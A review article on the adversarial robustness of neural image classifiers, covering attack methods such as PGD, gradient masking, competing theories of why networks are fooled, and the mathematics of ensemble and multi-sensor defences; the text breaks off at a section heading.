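# Adversarial robustness of neural networks through ensembles, multiple sensors and multiple viewpoints

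## What adversarial examples are and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the most studied case, the model is a neural network that classifies images, and a person notices nothing unusual about the altered image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) formalised the problem for deep networks as finding the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it to a chosen wrong class. Adversarial examples are also a concern for malware detectors, spam filters, voice assistants, the vision systems of self-driving cars, and any other system where someone could gain from a wrong answer.

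Redundancy is a natural response, because an attacker who can fool one network may find it harder to fool several at once, or a system that combines a camera with a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), or one that sees the same object from several sides. This has been difficult to verify, because defences of every sort have tended to look strong in their first tests and fail in later ones. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

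### Perturbations and budgets

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and y for its correct label. An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of small numbers, one for each pixel value, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The altered pixels must also stay within the valid brightness range. This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Researchers report a model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

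The size of a change to an input is usually measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.03, up or down, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Shifting only one pixel by 0.06 gives the same ℓ2 norm but twice the ℓ∞ norm. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows a small change to every pixel, while a limit on the ℓ2 norm also lets the attacker make a larger change to a few pixels.

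The standard budgets come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, it uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations, since changing all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

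Researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough that the true label should not change. They don't claim that a norm captures human vision or that real attackers would stay within the budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the restriction "highly limited" but defend it on practical grounds, because a model that fails against small-norm perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too. Withstanding small-norm perturbations is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand those threats.

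### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and any defence. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the top label. An attacker with neither can train or download a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on it and try the result on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works surprisingly often. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) cites an earlier finding that one adversarial example often fools classifiers that have different architectures or were trained on different subsets of the data, which is a problem for defences that rely on several networks.

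Transfer attacks are weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. A defence tested only against transfer attacks will therefore look more robust than it is.

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues therefore adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

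This is why defences are expected to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence it faces. Existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so their failure against a new one may only mean that their settings no longer fit. But an evaluation can include an adaptive attack and still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all new defence papers by then included one, up from almost none in 2017. They took thirteen such defences from leading conferences, including an ensemble method called Ensemble Diversity, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original evaluations had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without rethinking it for the new one.

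Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the testing of defences. A 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues tested whether language model agents could do it. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. These results are for models from early 2025 and are best read as a lower bound for later models.

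### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks are variants of projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and on the loss gradient, the direction in input space in which L grows fastest. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

x_new = Proj(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y))),

where α is the step size and Proj moves the result back inside the budget.

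Suppose the attack on the four-pixel image has a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. It begins at a random point within the budget, say 0.21, 0.49, 0.72 and 0.90, then computes the gradient and keeps only the signs. Suppose these are plus, minus, plus and plus, which means that brightening the first, third and fourth pixels and darkening the second would raise the loss. One step gives 0.22, 0.48, 0.73 and 0.91. If the signs stay the same, the next step would give 0.23, 0.47, 0.74 and 0.92, but the third pixel was originally 0.70 and may not exceed 0.73, so the projection sets it back to 0.73. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step and continues for tens or thousands of steps, often with restarts from other random points. It succeeds if the model's label becomes wrong. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks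 any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size ε. It is quick but weak, and many defences that stop it fail against other attacks.

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst perturbation by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Later work suggests this was too optimistic, at least for PGD with standard settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss function.

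### When the gradient misleads

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the winning probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss function to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model appears robust. Croce and Hein made the attack work again on one published model by dividing its scores by a constant. The effect can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks that had become extremely confident after training on voting data.

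Gradient masking makes a defence look strong only because the attack cannot get useful gradients from it, while the adversarial perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. For defences containing a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, they ran the real step forwards and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded, which a change of variables could fix.

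Randomised defences call for expectation over transformation, or EOT. If a defence applies a random transformation t to each input, the gradient from one draw is mostly noise. The attacker instead averages over n draws,

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

and feeds the average into PGD. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had invented the method for a different purpose, to make printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. There the random transformations are changes of pose, distance and lighting.

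Gradient masking can produce five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, a larger perturbation budget brings no more successes, and an unlimited budget still falls short of 100% success. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound, although researchers proposing new defences began to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent strength to masking. Some unusual defences do withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One failed under adaptive attacks, while another, which produced more realistic reconstructions,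 lost only a little accuracy.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack to create a test that needs no tuning. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The second uses the same scheme with a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, relies only on querying the model. RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, but it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 published models. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

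The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny changes to the input can change the output abruptly. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts. RobustBench now raises a warning when Square Attack improves noticeably on the gradient-based attacks. Its leaderboard also excludes models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. A redundant system that draws random views at test time is therefore excluded, and testing it requires an adaptive attack built by hand.

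AutoAttack remained the standard tool behind RobustBench in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The more serious current complaint is that defences are ranked at a single perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues varied ε in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the rankings under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε, as the 2019 guidelines already did.

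### Redundancy, fusion and consensus

An ensemble passes one input through several networks, called its members, and combines their outputs. A multimodal system combines different kinds of input, or modalities, such as camera images, lidar, radar, sound and text. A multi-view system uses images of one object taken from several positions, by several cameras or one that moves. All members of an ensemble receive the same perturbed pixels, so an attacker needs one δ that misleads enough of them. With two sensors, the difficulty of an attack depends largely on whether the attacker can interfere with both. With several viewpoints, one alteration of the object has to work in every view, which is what EOT optimises for.

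Systems with several modalities also differ in where they combine the data. Early fusion stacks the raw inputs and gives them to one network. This network can learn relations between the sensors, but *InterFuserDVS* (2026), a study of driving systems, warns of poor alignment and of "modality collapse", in which the network ignores the weaker sensor. Middle fusion extracts features from each modality and merges them. *UL-DD* (2025), which introduces a dataset for detecting drowsy drivers, rates it the most accurate option in most cases, but also the most resource-intensive. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and combines only the predictions. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) observes that it can keep working when a sensor drops out, though its overall accuracy is often lower. According to *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025), a bad input can corrupt the shared features of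 a middle-fusion model, whereas late fusion confines the damage to one branch. These observations concern noisy or missing data and do not establish how each design behaves under attack, when an attacker deliberately picks the worst case.

Late fusion and ensembles both need a rule for combining their members' outputs. Suppose three models classify a sign as either a stop sign or a speed limit, and give "stop" probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and, after an attack on the third, 0.05. The average is 0.42, so the system reports a speed limit. A majority vote still gives "stop", and so does the median, 0.60. A rule that requires unanimity would abstain. Averages let one very confident member outweigh the others (weights can reduce or worsen this), while votes and medians limit each member's influence. Voting makes testing harder, though, because the output does not change until a member's vote changes.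 The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a voting ensemble can mask gradients unintentionally. Abstention also complicates evaluation, because a system that rejects every doubtful input makes few errors but may be useless. Carlini and colleagues ask that evaluations of such systems show how much accuracy on clean inputs is lost at each rejection threshold.

The two main alternatives to redundancy are adversarial training and detection. In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. Detection adds a detector, a component meant to flag or reject attacked inputs.

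### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why small perturbations fool networks and how much harder attacks should become as models are added, so long as its assumptions resemble trained networks. A proof about a particular model establishes a certified radius around an input, a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a proof gives a lower bound on robustness and an attack gives an upper bound. If proofs cover 40% of the test images and the best attack leaves 60% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. The gap is often wide, and a proof about test images guarantees nothing about new images.

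Benchmark experiments give the upper bounds on robustness. They allow comparisons across many models, but each figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it and applies to one perturbation budget and one norm. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

Physical tests show whether an attack survives printing, lighting, camera noise and movement. In the best-known one, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues photographed a 3D-printed turtle 100 times from various viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. The test covered two objects and one classifier, but it is firm evidence that an object can fool a classifier from many viewpoints. A failed physical attack is much harder to interpret, because a better-designed object might have succeeded.

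## Theories of why a single network is easily fooled

A second network, sensor or viewpoint helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness, so whether redundancy helps depends on what causes the weakness. The two most influential explanations are that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, and that they rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter. A newer explanation is that networks store more concepts than their internal representations have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another.

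### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

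ε × m × n,

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 give a shift of 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. In a two-class model that converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, this turns 60% confidence in the right class into 36%. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because the pushes mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the score by only 0.017.

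Designers build deep networks from components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. The main evidence that this makes networks easy to fool is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around the input. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits legible. This raised the error of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. As an image moved steadily along the attack direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the network misclassified the image over a wide, continuous range of changes.

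*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that networks are linear. A network made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each. The paper found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, and that gradient-sign directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. The network is therefore not linear over the whole perturbation. Small changes can still add up if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, so a weaker version of the arithmetic above still applies. That arithmetic does not explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

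On this account, an attack transfers to a second model whenever its direction overlaps enough with that model's loss gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* conjectures that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, which would also explain why they often make the same mistake. When a deep network and a shallow linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model chose the same label as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

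The same paper tested an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. Attacking the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, and attacking a single member still produced 87.9%, so the other eleven networks added very little protection. However, the test favoured transfer because the networks shared an architecture and a training set, and the budget was large.

### Non-robust features

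Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

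E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose that ear shape and a faint fur texture both have an average value of 0.5, and that an attacker can lower the ear-shape value by only 0.1 but the texture value by 0.8. Ear shape then stays at 0.4 and still indicates the right class, while texture falls to −0.3 and indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using the texture.

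In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. To a person, the training labels would look unrelated to the images, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered images.

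Some of that accuracy could come from traces of robust features that leaked into the perturbations, and Gabriel Goh showed that a small part of it does. A second version of the experiment, in which the new class followed a fixed rule, largely answers this objection. For example, every dog was labelled a frog. The visible features now consistently indicated the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do badly on normal images. The new network still scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

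The reverse experiment was less conclusive. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust model. Crawford and colleagues replicated this and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normal model. At 8/255, the model's robust accuracy was only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that the model had gone back to using non-robust features despite training on the filtered images.

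If non-robust features belong to the data, independently trained models should pick up many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool all of these models. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but the theory had predicted this pattern.

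Some adversarial examples work differently. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained identically, and a model trained on them learns nothing useful. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, training on such examples gave 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy, about chance. They call these examples adversarial bugs. To measure how common the bugs are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more networks from different random starts for each attacked network, and recorded how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a quirk of the attacked network, and a value near 1 indicates that the other networks responded as if the class had changed.

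At a perturbation budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1, meaning they had little effect on four other networks. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 8/255, the standard budget, almost every successful attack therefore also affected the other four networks. But all five networks had the same architecture and training data, so the result is weak evidence about more varied ensembles.

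Bugs and non-robust features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but left the average perturbation needed to alter the features at 0.013 in ℓ∞. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

### Superposition and interference

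Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns a network uses but not how it stores them. The superposition account describes this storage using an idea from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally. A layer with d units produces d numbers for each input, which together form a point in a d-dimensional space. A common hypothesis is that the network represents each feature as a direction in this space, and that the distance along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network stores many more than d features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. It can do this because most features are absent from most inputs.

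The cost of superposition is interference. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, the sum is small, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses it. An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose the target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the perturbation raises each of these by 0.2. The reading for the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although the feature itself is absent. The perturbation looks like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. The attacker can repeat the trick at every layer, since the false activations in one layer are inputs to the next.

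Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether each affects the other, using a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. Across 30 models, they varied how often each feature was present, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models stored fewer features per unit, and in the pair of models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was half as large. Some were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions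 seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real network, so the evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 image classifiers with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and it should work better when there is less superposition. The autoencoders consistently reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers better. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but anything else that made the activations simpler might have the same effect. Projected gradient descent attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the account predicts. The fast gradient sign method raised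 it only to 128, although it also fools networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the form an attack should take. In their toy task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the input with a matrix W and then scores each class k by comparing the result with a class direction w_k. The ℓ2 perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

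Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The attack still changes an input unrelated to either class if that input's own class direction overlaps with w_k − w_j. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted attacks was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones.

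Using as many dimensions as classes removed the compression, and 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

The results for real image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They compared each attack's effect on the classes not involved in it with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Widening the layer did not make the network robust, as accuracy under attack at a budget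 of 2/255 was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Interference in the final layer therefore affects the attacks on these networks but can't be the main reason they succeed. Interference in earlier layers might be, though nobody has shown this.

The superposition account is more specific about transfer than the other two. Features that often occur together lead a network to arrange its features in particular ways, so models trained on strongly correlated data should have similar overlaps and share adversarial examples. In the toy task, 5% of attacks transferred between models when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes. Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also reached similar arrangements from different random starts. When Stevinson and colleagues started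 from a network pretrained on millions of other images, the final arrangement varied randomly between runs. Many modern classifiers may therefore not share a similar arrangement in their last layer.

### Why robust training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not explain why. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that it makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 units, but set which features were robust by multiplying 30 by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that a perturbation could easily overwhelm the weak ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. The normally trained network dropped none at the two highest levels.

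The result connects the feature and superposition accounts, but the experiment's design made it likely. The perturbation budget was 10% of the average length of the input, most of which comes from the 30 strong features. This was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attack could overwhelm any weak feature. The network only had to reconstruct its input, so discarding such small values added little error. Non-robust features can be useful in a real classifier, as the relabelling experiment showed, and nobody has yet checked whether adversarial training discards them in the same way.

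### What a second model would share

All three theories predict that attacks should transfer between models that learn similar functions, but they differ on what makes the functions similar. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same outputs from differently arranged internal representations, so any perturbation of the input changes both networks' outputs in the same way. This qualifies the superposition account, because similar overlaps are one way for models to share weaknesses, but not the only way.

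By contrast, a perturbation added directly to the first network's internal representation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, if the second's representation is a random rotation of the first's. With 512 dimensions, the average size of its effect on the second network is about 3.5% of that on the first. Gupta and colleagues also found, in ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seeds, that attacks on the pixels transferred with little or no loss, while attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Different internal representations alone therefore won't protect an ensemble against attacks on the pixels.

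Ordinary networks with different architectures may share fewer weaknesses than the early results suggested. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models, because a budget of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse any model. At 4/255, they found weak transfer between ordinary classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between some ordinary models, but mainly between closely related ones, such as the small and large versions of one architecture. In both papers, adversarially trained models shared weaknesses much more widely, even across different architectures.

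None of the theories predicted this outright, but the feature account is consistent with it. If adversarial training leaves each network with a smaller set of robust features, independently trained networks have fewer ways to differ, and a perturbation strong enough to alter those features should affect all the networks. Making every member of an ensemble more robust could therefore make their remaining failures more similar.

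Transfer also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors of AI-generated or manipulated faces. Shared architecture influenced transfer more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data influenced it more for another. A model may resist a transfer attack only because it is a poor match for the surrogate. An ensemble whose members look independent under one attack can share a weakness that a different attack exploits.

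### What a second sensor or viewpoint would share

None of these studies tested multiple sensors, so predictions about them are inferences. A perturbation of camera pixels has no counterpart in a lidar scan, so it should not transfer to a separate lidar network. That network would still have its own weaknesses if it has many inputs, relies on fragile patterns or stores features in superposition. An attacker who can interfere with both sensors would have to fool two networks, which is not necessarily hard. Superposition could also allow an attack on the camera alone to corrupt the shared features of a middle-fusion model, since camera and lidar features may overlap in the merged representation.

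Two camera views usually pass through the same network, or through networks trained on similar images, so both views should be vulnerable to the same kinds of pattern. On the linear account, a perturbation computed for one view would lose most of its effect in another, because each change has to match a particular weight. A non-robust feature depends less on position, since a network that recognises a texture can usually recognise it elsewhere in the image.

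Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. The networks still gave the attacker's chosen label to 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples, but to only 3.9% of the adversarial bugs. They classified 85.7% of the bugs correctly. Extra views should therefore remove bugs more reliably than attacks on non-robust features. However, the networks had seen the same transformations in training, and a real change of viewpoint alters an image much more.

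### Where the explanations agree and what they leave open

The theories are largely compatible. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, the best attack follows a fixed set of weights, as in the linear explanation, and superposition determines those weights. A network can also learn non-robust features from the data and store them in superposition.

The two theories differ on whether fragility is a property of the data or of the network. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust or not based on the data and the perturbation budget. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Neither theory explains every case. The toy experiments show that compression alone can create adversarial examples, but the linear classifier for 3s and 7s was almost completely fooled even though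 it had no hidden layer in which to store features. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a large network. Adversarial bugs are only partly explained, since Crawford and colleagues connect them to sharp dips in the loss around an input but not to any particular feature or overlap. The theories also don't explain why people are so much harder to fool. One hypothesis is that human vision takes in many slightly different versions of each object.

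## The mathematics of fooling several models at once

Suppose three classifiers each misclassify 20% of images and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is wrong when exactly two err (probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three err (probability 0.2³ = 0.008). The ensemble therefore errs on 10.4% of images, about half as many as each member. With nine such members, the error rate falls to 2.0%. This is the usual argument for ensembles, and it is sound for mistakes that arise by chance.

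Majority voting among independent members fails against an attacker, who does not pick perturbations at random. If each of three members is fooled on a given image by 20% of the perturbations within the budget, independently of the others, then 10.4% of the perturbations fool the majority. Random noise would usually leave the vote intact, but the attacker needs only one of these perturbations and can use gradients to search for it. Adding members makes such perturbations rarer, but some will always exist as long as the members are independent. The defender therefore needs more than independence and must find members for which no single perturbation fools a majority.

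The members' individual failure rates under attack do not determine how robust their majority vote is either. If an attacker can fool each of three members on 20% of images, the share of images on which one perturbation fools at least two of them could be anything from 0% to 30%. It is 0% if no perturbation fools two members at once, and 30% if each of the three pairs can be fooled together on a different 10% of images. In the second case, the vote is less robust than any of its members.

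### The cost of fooling an average of linear models

The protection an ensemble can give is easiest to calculate for linear models under an ℓ2 budget. Suppose the ensemble averages the scores of M members, each positive for the right class and negative for the wrong one. Every member gives the image the same score m, called the margin. Each member's gradient g_i has length 1, so an attacker needs a perturbation of length m to fool that member alone. Every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity s, which is 0 if they are at right angles.

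A perturbation δ changes the average score by ḡ · δ, where ḡ is the average of the gradients. The cheapest attack moves directly against ḡ and needs a length of m/‖ḡ‖. The squared length of ḡ contains M terms equal to 1, one for each gradient with itself, and M(M − 1) terms equal to s, one for each ordered pair:

‖ḡ‖² = (M + M(M − 1)s) / M² = (1 + (M − 1)s) / M.

Fooling the average therefore costs

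m · √(M / (1 + (M − 1)s)).

For nine members, the required perturbation is 3m if the gradients are at right angles but only 1.34m if s is 0.5. Whenever s is above 0, the required perturbation never exceeds m/√s, however many members there are. At s = 0.5 that limit is 1.41m, so going from nine members to 100 increases the required perturbation by only about 5%. Making the members less similar helps far more, since the limit rises to 3.16m at s = 0.1.

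By symmetry, the cheapest attack on the average lowers every member's score by exactly m, so it brings all of them to the point of error together. An attacker who wants to fool only k of the members pays the same price as for an ensemble of size k. This gives the costs of attacking nine members under different consensus rules:

| What the attacker achieves | s = 0 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fools one member | 1.00m | 1.00m |
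| Fools five members, enough to win a majority vote | 2.24m | 1.29m |
| Fools the average, or all nine members | 3.00m | 1.34m |

In this setting, a majority vote is easier to fool than an average because the attacker can ignore four of the members. A unanimity rule is as hard to force into a wrong answer as an average, but an attacker can make it abstain by fooling a single member.

The calculation assumes that there are two classes, that the members are linear up to the decision boundary, that their margins, gradient lengths and pairwise similarities are equal, and that the attacker knows every member. It also ignores the limits on pixel brightness. Real ensembles violate all of these assumptions. With many classes, for example, the attacker can target whichever wrong class requires the smallest change to the input.

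Changing the norm matters most. Under ℓ∞, the budget needed to fool the average is m divided by the sum of the absolute values in ḡ. If nine members each use a different ninth of the pixels, their gradients are at right angles. Under ℓ2 the attacker then has to divide a fixed length among nine regions and needs a perturbation of length 3m. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can change every pixel by the full budget, so fooling all nine takes no larger a budget than fooling one. An ensemble adds protection under ℓ∞ only if its members' gradients have opposite signs at some of the same pixels.

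The formula also allows s to be slightly negative. At s = −1/(M − 1), the gradients cancel out and no perturbation changes the average. But such an ensemble gives the same output for every image, so it is useless as a classifier. If all members are accurate on the same data, some of the same changes to an image must raise the correct class's score in each of them.

### Bounds on transfer between curved models

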